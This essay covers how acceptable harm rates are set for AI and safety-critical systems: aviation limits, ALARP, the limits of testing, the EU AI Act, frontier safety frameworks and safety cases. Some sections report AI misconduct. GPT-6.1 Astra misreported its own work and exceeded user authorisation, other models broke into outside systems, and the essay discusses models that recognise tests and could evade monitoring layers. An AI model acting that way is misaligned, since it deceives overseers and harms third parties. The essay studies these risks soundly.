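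A strict order of priorities puts harm first and uses performance only to break ties. The user always takes the safer design, never fails on purpose and never trades serious harm for small gains. But she must give up any amount of performance for any reduction in harm, however small. In the regression example, she would have to accept the extra error of the line with no gap, even if nobody would notice a gap of 0.1. With real data, exact ties hardly ever occur, so performance would almost never affect her choice.

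A milder version is to find the best performance available within the limit, then choose the least harmful option within, say, 2% of it. The always-safe learner's error is only 1.3% higher than that of the learner that fails on purpose, so this rule selects the safe learner. However, adding a better-performing option moves the 2% band, which can change which of two older options the user picks even though neither has changed.

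Anyone who sets a limit must also decide what it applies to. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examine people who believe that killing an innocent person is always wrong but cannot be sure who is innocent. If such people allow an act whenever the risk of wrongdoing is small enough, they may have to approve two acts separately and condemn doing both. Under a 5% limit, two independent acts with a 3% risk each are acceptable separately, but the risk that at least one is wrong is 5.9%. The university that retrains its model every month has the same problem. Adding up expected harm avoids it, because the total is the same however the user groups the acts.

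Arzac advises finding the best solution at every level of the limit and choosing among them afterwards. For the job applicants, lowering the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the mean squared error by 0.078, and lowering it from 0.1 to zero raises it by another 0.093. A user who sees these figures can decide whether the second step is worth the added error without first choosing a λ. With real data, she has to calculate the error at each tolerance from the data used to choose the candidate, not from the test data.

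## How regulators and developers set acceptable failure rates

The user of a Seldonian learner chooses the tolerance and the failure probability. When a product can harm people who had no say in its design, a regulator or the manufacturer usually makes that choice. The best-known limit comes from aviation. A *catastrophic failure condition* is a state, caused by one or more faults, that would probably destroy a large aircraft. Each such condition may occur on average no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

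### Where the aviation figure comes from

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to accident records. About 10% of accidents were thought to involve faults in aircraft systems, which came to four accidents per 10 million flight hours. To improve on this, the target for all systems together became less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

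The number therefore depends on an old accident rate, a hoped-for fourfold improvement and a round-number guess at how many such conditions an aircraft has. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the target accident rate.

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours appears in guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *AC 25.1309-1B*, but not in US law. The FAA rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a given type. European guidance treats such figures as aids to engineering judgement. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, which roughly fits the wording of the rule. But 100 such conditions would cause about six accidents.

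In the terms used for learners, 10⁻⁹ is a limit on the harm rate p. The manufacturer calculates an average probability and does not have to state δ, the chance that the calculation is wrong. For hardware, engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts. If three independent power supplies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the probability that all three fail in that hour is 10⁻⁹. US rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, which gives some protection against errors in the calculation. If the manufacturer cannot satisfy the regulator, the aircraft is not certified.

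### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to keep reducing risk even after meeting a limit. They must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, gave figures for this rule in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is generally intolerable, and that a risk below about one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the employer has to weigh each precaution.

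Suppose 100 workers each face an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for 20 years, so 0.2 deaths are expected. A machine guard would halve the risk and prevent 0.1 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard's benefit is worth £200,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer has to buy the guard unless it costs more than £600,000. The regulator has not set a fixed factor, so the employer and an inspector can disagree about whether three is the right multiple.

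ALARP thus combines a limit on risk with a monetary value on harm, which gives an employer a reason to make a design safer even after it meets the limit. It still depends on the employer's estimate of the risk, which can be very hard to obtain for software.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can show that software meets the failure rates aviation requires. They consider three methods.

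- **Testing the finished program.** By the zero-failure rule, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour with δ = 0.05 takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One computer would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 computers running in parallel would need 34 years.
- **Extrapolating from earlier faults.** *Reliability growth models* use the rate at which programmers find and fix faults to predict how many failures remain. Butler and Finelli find that these models still need far too much testing.
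- **Running several programs at once.** If separate teams write two programs for the same task and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰, provided that their failures are independent. If the second program fails in just 1% of the hours when the first does, the probability is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Confirming independence at this level would again take too much testing.

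There is also direct evidence against independence. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that ran 27 separately written programs on a million tests each. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that these models did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". The standard instead controls how developers write, review and test their code. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high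 reliability.

Bev Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. A rule of thumb he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993 illustrates this. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

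By this argument, if a regulator copied aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit into a rule for AI, no test could confirm that a system met it. Testing could still be feasible for less demanding limits, such as one harm in 1,000 uses.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are common enough to count, but so rare per mile that measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes a lot of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400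 years.

The calculation assumed a small test fleet, and commercial services have since grown much larger. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Waymo's own figures up to September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed a reduction of about 90%.

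The evidence on injuries is strong, although it comes from the company and depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads where the taxis drive. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would occur about a quarter of the time if the taxis were only as safe as human drivers. Anyone who infers a lower death rate from the injury figures assumes that the two fall together, which is plausible but not certain, since a rare software fault could cause an unusual kind of fatal crash.

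The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for market entry, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At 25 miles per hour, this is one death per 250 million miles, a bit over a third of the American rate in RAND's report. Demonstrating it with δ = 0.05 would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and leaves the measurement to later work.

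### What European AI law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include software that decides who gets into university. The Brazilian grade predictor would probably count as high-risk if a university used it for admissions.

The provider is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the *residual risk*, the risk left after all precautions, is acceptable. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use.

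The Act contains no figure for acceptable risk, accuracy or failure probability, and does not require a confidence level. A provider could set the tolerance for the gap between men and women at 0.05 grade points or at 0.2, if it could defend the choice. It could also report a measured gap of 0.04 without saying whether the sample was 100 students or 10,000.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the EU AI Act. A single failure probability would make little sense in standards that cover both exam marking and machinery. A more likely model is ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A standard could still require every provider to report a sample size and a confidence bound, which would make the chosen thresholds much easier to check.

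For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already need approval, such as medical devices. If a system does not comply, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

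#### The code for general-purpose models

Separate duties cover the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define *risk tiers* for each large-scale danger, such as help with biological weapons. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and they may also include estimates of risk. The company must then explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable.

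The code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the measurements and safeguards. The margin has the same purpose as the one in a Seldonian safety test, but it has no formula and no δ. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the process, and some assessments also require independent evaluators.

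OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company plans to meet these duties and those of a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no numerical threshold for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which could mean one in ten or one in 10,000.

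### Proposals for numbers and proofs

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue for explicit numbers in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A *risk threshold* limits the probability of a harm of a given size, whereas a *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Risk thresholds address what people care about, but current methods estimate the risks of advanced AI poorly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models.

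This seems a sensible use of uncertain estimates, but a model can stay below a capability threshold and still exceed the risk threshold it is based on if someone misjudged the link between the two. To bound the total failure probability, a developer would have to include the chance of that mistake.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to replace most of the testing with proof. The design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may be absolute or bound the probability of failure. For an insulin pump, it might show that the probability of dangerously low blood sugar is at most one in a million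 per day for every pattern of meals in the model.

A proof can establish much smaller probabilities of failure than testing can, so it offers a way around Butler and Finelli's argument. But as with any guarantee, the total risk includes the chance that the model it assumes is wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can describe the physical world, and especially people, in enough detail for a proof about harm to hold in reality.

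Supporters can reply that the model can be inexact as long as it covers a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth, just as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest plausible load. This works better for an insulin pump, where a model needs only a few variables, than for a chatbot that can advise millions of people about anything. The critics currently have the stronger case on general-purpose systems, because no one has produced the kind of world model required.

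### Safety cases

Developers of the largest models have moved towards a less formal kind of argument, called a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI and takes "safe enough" to mean not posing unacceptable risk. That definition does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so somebody still has to choose the limit before a safety case can pass or fail.

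OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea before a model is finished. The company wants structured safety documentation before every large run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

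OpenAI's guidelines cover how to train models to behave as intended, contain them and monitor them. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions live monitors that can pause a run automatically, tamper-proof records and "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise when they are being tested. It also notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI does not seem to have published figures for the thresholds.

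In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would have approval come from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This makes statistical sense because attempts are more common than successes, so counting them reveals a problem with less data.

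OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Suppose each layer fails one time in 100. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together one time in 100 million. If a model that gets past the first layer has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of the others, all four would fail together one time in 100,000. Butler and Finelli's objection to counting on programs to fail independently applies here too, and a capable model may also look for ways around all the layers at once.

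Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes relying on safety cases and outside auditors to slow AI development. He points out that a company can cause harm without deploying anything, for instance if someone steals its research, and that stopping just short of a dangerous model may be too late. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

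OpenAI's focus on training partly addresses the worry about timing, but not the stronger objection, which is about judgement. Without a stated limit, a determined company can nearly always find an argument that its risk is acceptable, and an auditor has no definite standard to hold it to.

### Promises to stop

A safety test constrains a developer only if failing it has consequences. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by the model evaluator METR, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such conditions at two capability levels. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, its capability is rated High, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. If a model could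 open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, its capability is rated Critical, and the safeguards must also be in place during development.

Anthropic's earlier rules similarly required a case that risks from misaligned models had been reduced "to acceptable levels", without giving a number (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

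The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company may only let a less careful one take the lead. That could be true, but the change makes the consequence of a failed test depend on what competitors are doing. A Seldonian learner with the same rule would return a solution that failed its safety test whenever somebody else was about to release a similar one.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits to address this problem. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each capability threshold. The main measure would be *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

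Perplexity is easy to compute, but it measures capability rather than harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are also hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

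Here is how the main approaches compare:

| Approach | Who sets the limit | Published probability | Confidence level | Who checks | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Regulator | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition | None | Regulator | No certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | None | None | Usually the provider | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
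| EU code for general-purpose models | Developer | None | None, but a safety margin | AI Office and some outside evaluators | More safeguards, or no release |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | OpenAI | None found in public summaries | None found in public summaries | OpenAI's senior staff | Pause or roll back the run |
| Anthropic's policy 3.0 | Anthropic | No overall figure | No overall figure | Mainly Anthropic | A pause depends partly on competitors |

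### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised. The model could do more complex tasks without help than earlier models could. But it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done, and it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised.

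OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the press that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two unnamed safety evaluations. None of this coverage gives a numerical bar, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the bar was or how far the model fell short of it.

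Jain also described the decision as a trade-off. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the aim is to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. It is unclear whether OpenAI set a limit on harm, as a bar implies, or weighed harm against benefits, as a balance implies.

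A numerical limit would have been feasible for this kind of behaviour. Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 1% of test tasks, and the limit allows the new one to do so at most half a percentage point more often, with δ = 0.05. If the two models are equally good, testing each on about 6,800 tasks would give the new one a 90% chance of passing. It is harder to establish whether a model that recognises a test behaves the same way in real use. If it does not, the test tasks do not represent real use, and running more of them would not correct the error.

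The decision resembles a learner's refusal, with GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. Refusing gave up fairly little, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. According to thezvi, OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning. Repeating the same evaluations on each new version until one passes would raise the chance of releasing an unsafe model, as with a learner that reuses its test data.

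This case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up performance for safety, but one case is not enough to establish how often. Nobody outside the company knows how many earlier models narrowly met the safety standard.

### Who should choose δ

A developer earns money from a more capable model and its customers get better tools, but the model's failures may harm other people. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accessed an Australian health database. The people whose systems and records were accessed had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments.

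Liability can make a developer too careless or too cautious, depending on how much of a failure's cost it must pay. Suppose a release would earn the developer 100 and benefit its customers by another 100, while a failure would cost society 10,000. If the developer had to pay only 10% of that cost, it would gain on average from any release with a failure probability below 100/1,000, or 10%. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the release is worthwhile only below 200/10,000, or 2%. A developer that had to pay the full cost would release only below 1%, because it ignores its customers' gains.

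Some people would still rely on liability. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, points to the civil and criminal penalties companies may face for rogue agents and calls the proposal to slow development a distraction. Relying on liability is reasonable for harms a company can pay for, but no court can collect full compensation for a catastrophe that exceeds what the company can pay. Similarly, thezvi argues that some expected damage may be acceptable if it is well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay, but that unbounded damage is different.

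In the same article, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, takes the opposite view. He wants AI companies to learn from experts in aviation and nuclear engineering. He argues that the companies use far less redundancy and rigour than those fields do, even though losing control of an AI system could do more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

Letting the user choose δ works best when the user gets both the benefit and the harm. A patient with diabetes might accept a slightly higher risk of low blood sugar for better control overall, and her doctor can explain the choice. The case for this is much weaker when the user is a university and the harm falls on applicants. Thomas and colleagues designed their framework so that users could set limits without being experts in statistics, but this does not give users a reason to set strict ones.

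*Leaving δ to the developer* lets those who know the system best set the limit and change it quickly as they learn more. It also lets them accept a higher failure rate when a competitor is close. A common standard would reduce this competitive pressure, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The members would still share an interest in a limit that their own models can meet.

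Letting the state set δ gives people who are neither customers nor shareholders a say in it. Governments can demand evidence and block a release. In the paper PYMNTS describes, 22 scientists and other experts ask for auditors inside AI companies and "concrete safety requirements". But officials depend on developers for much of their information. They may also be slow, come under the industry's influence, or be too strict if people blame them for accidents but not for useful products that never appeared.

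When a system can harm people who neither build nor use it, the state has the best claim to set the largest acceptable harm rate and the confidence level, 1 − δ, at which a developer must demonstrate that the system meets it. The developer can choose how to meet these requirements, and users can insist on stricter ones. An independent tester should hold the test data, because a developer that can see the data can tune its model to pass. The limit also has to be high enough for a test to confirm, so the state would need additional rules on containment and design for the rarest and worst harms. Aviation rules similarly forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

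Only a state, or several acting together, can also count failures across companies. If 20 developers each train ten systems a year, and each system has up to a 5% chance of being unsafe (δ = 0.05), as many as ten unsafe systems can be expected every year even if every developer meets its guarantee. To hold the yearly chance of even one unsafe system to 5%, each system would need a δ of 0.00025. If the limit is one harm in 1,000 uses, each system would then have to complete about 8,300 test cases without causing harm, up from about 3,000.
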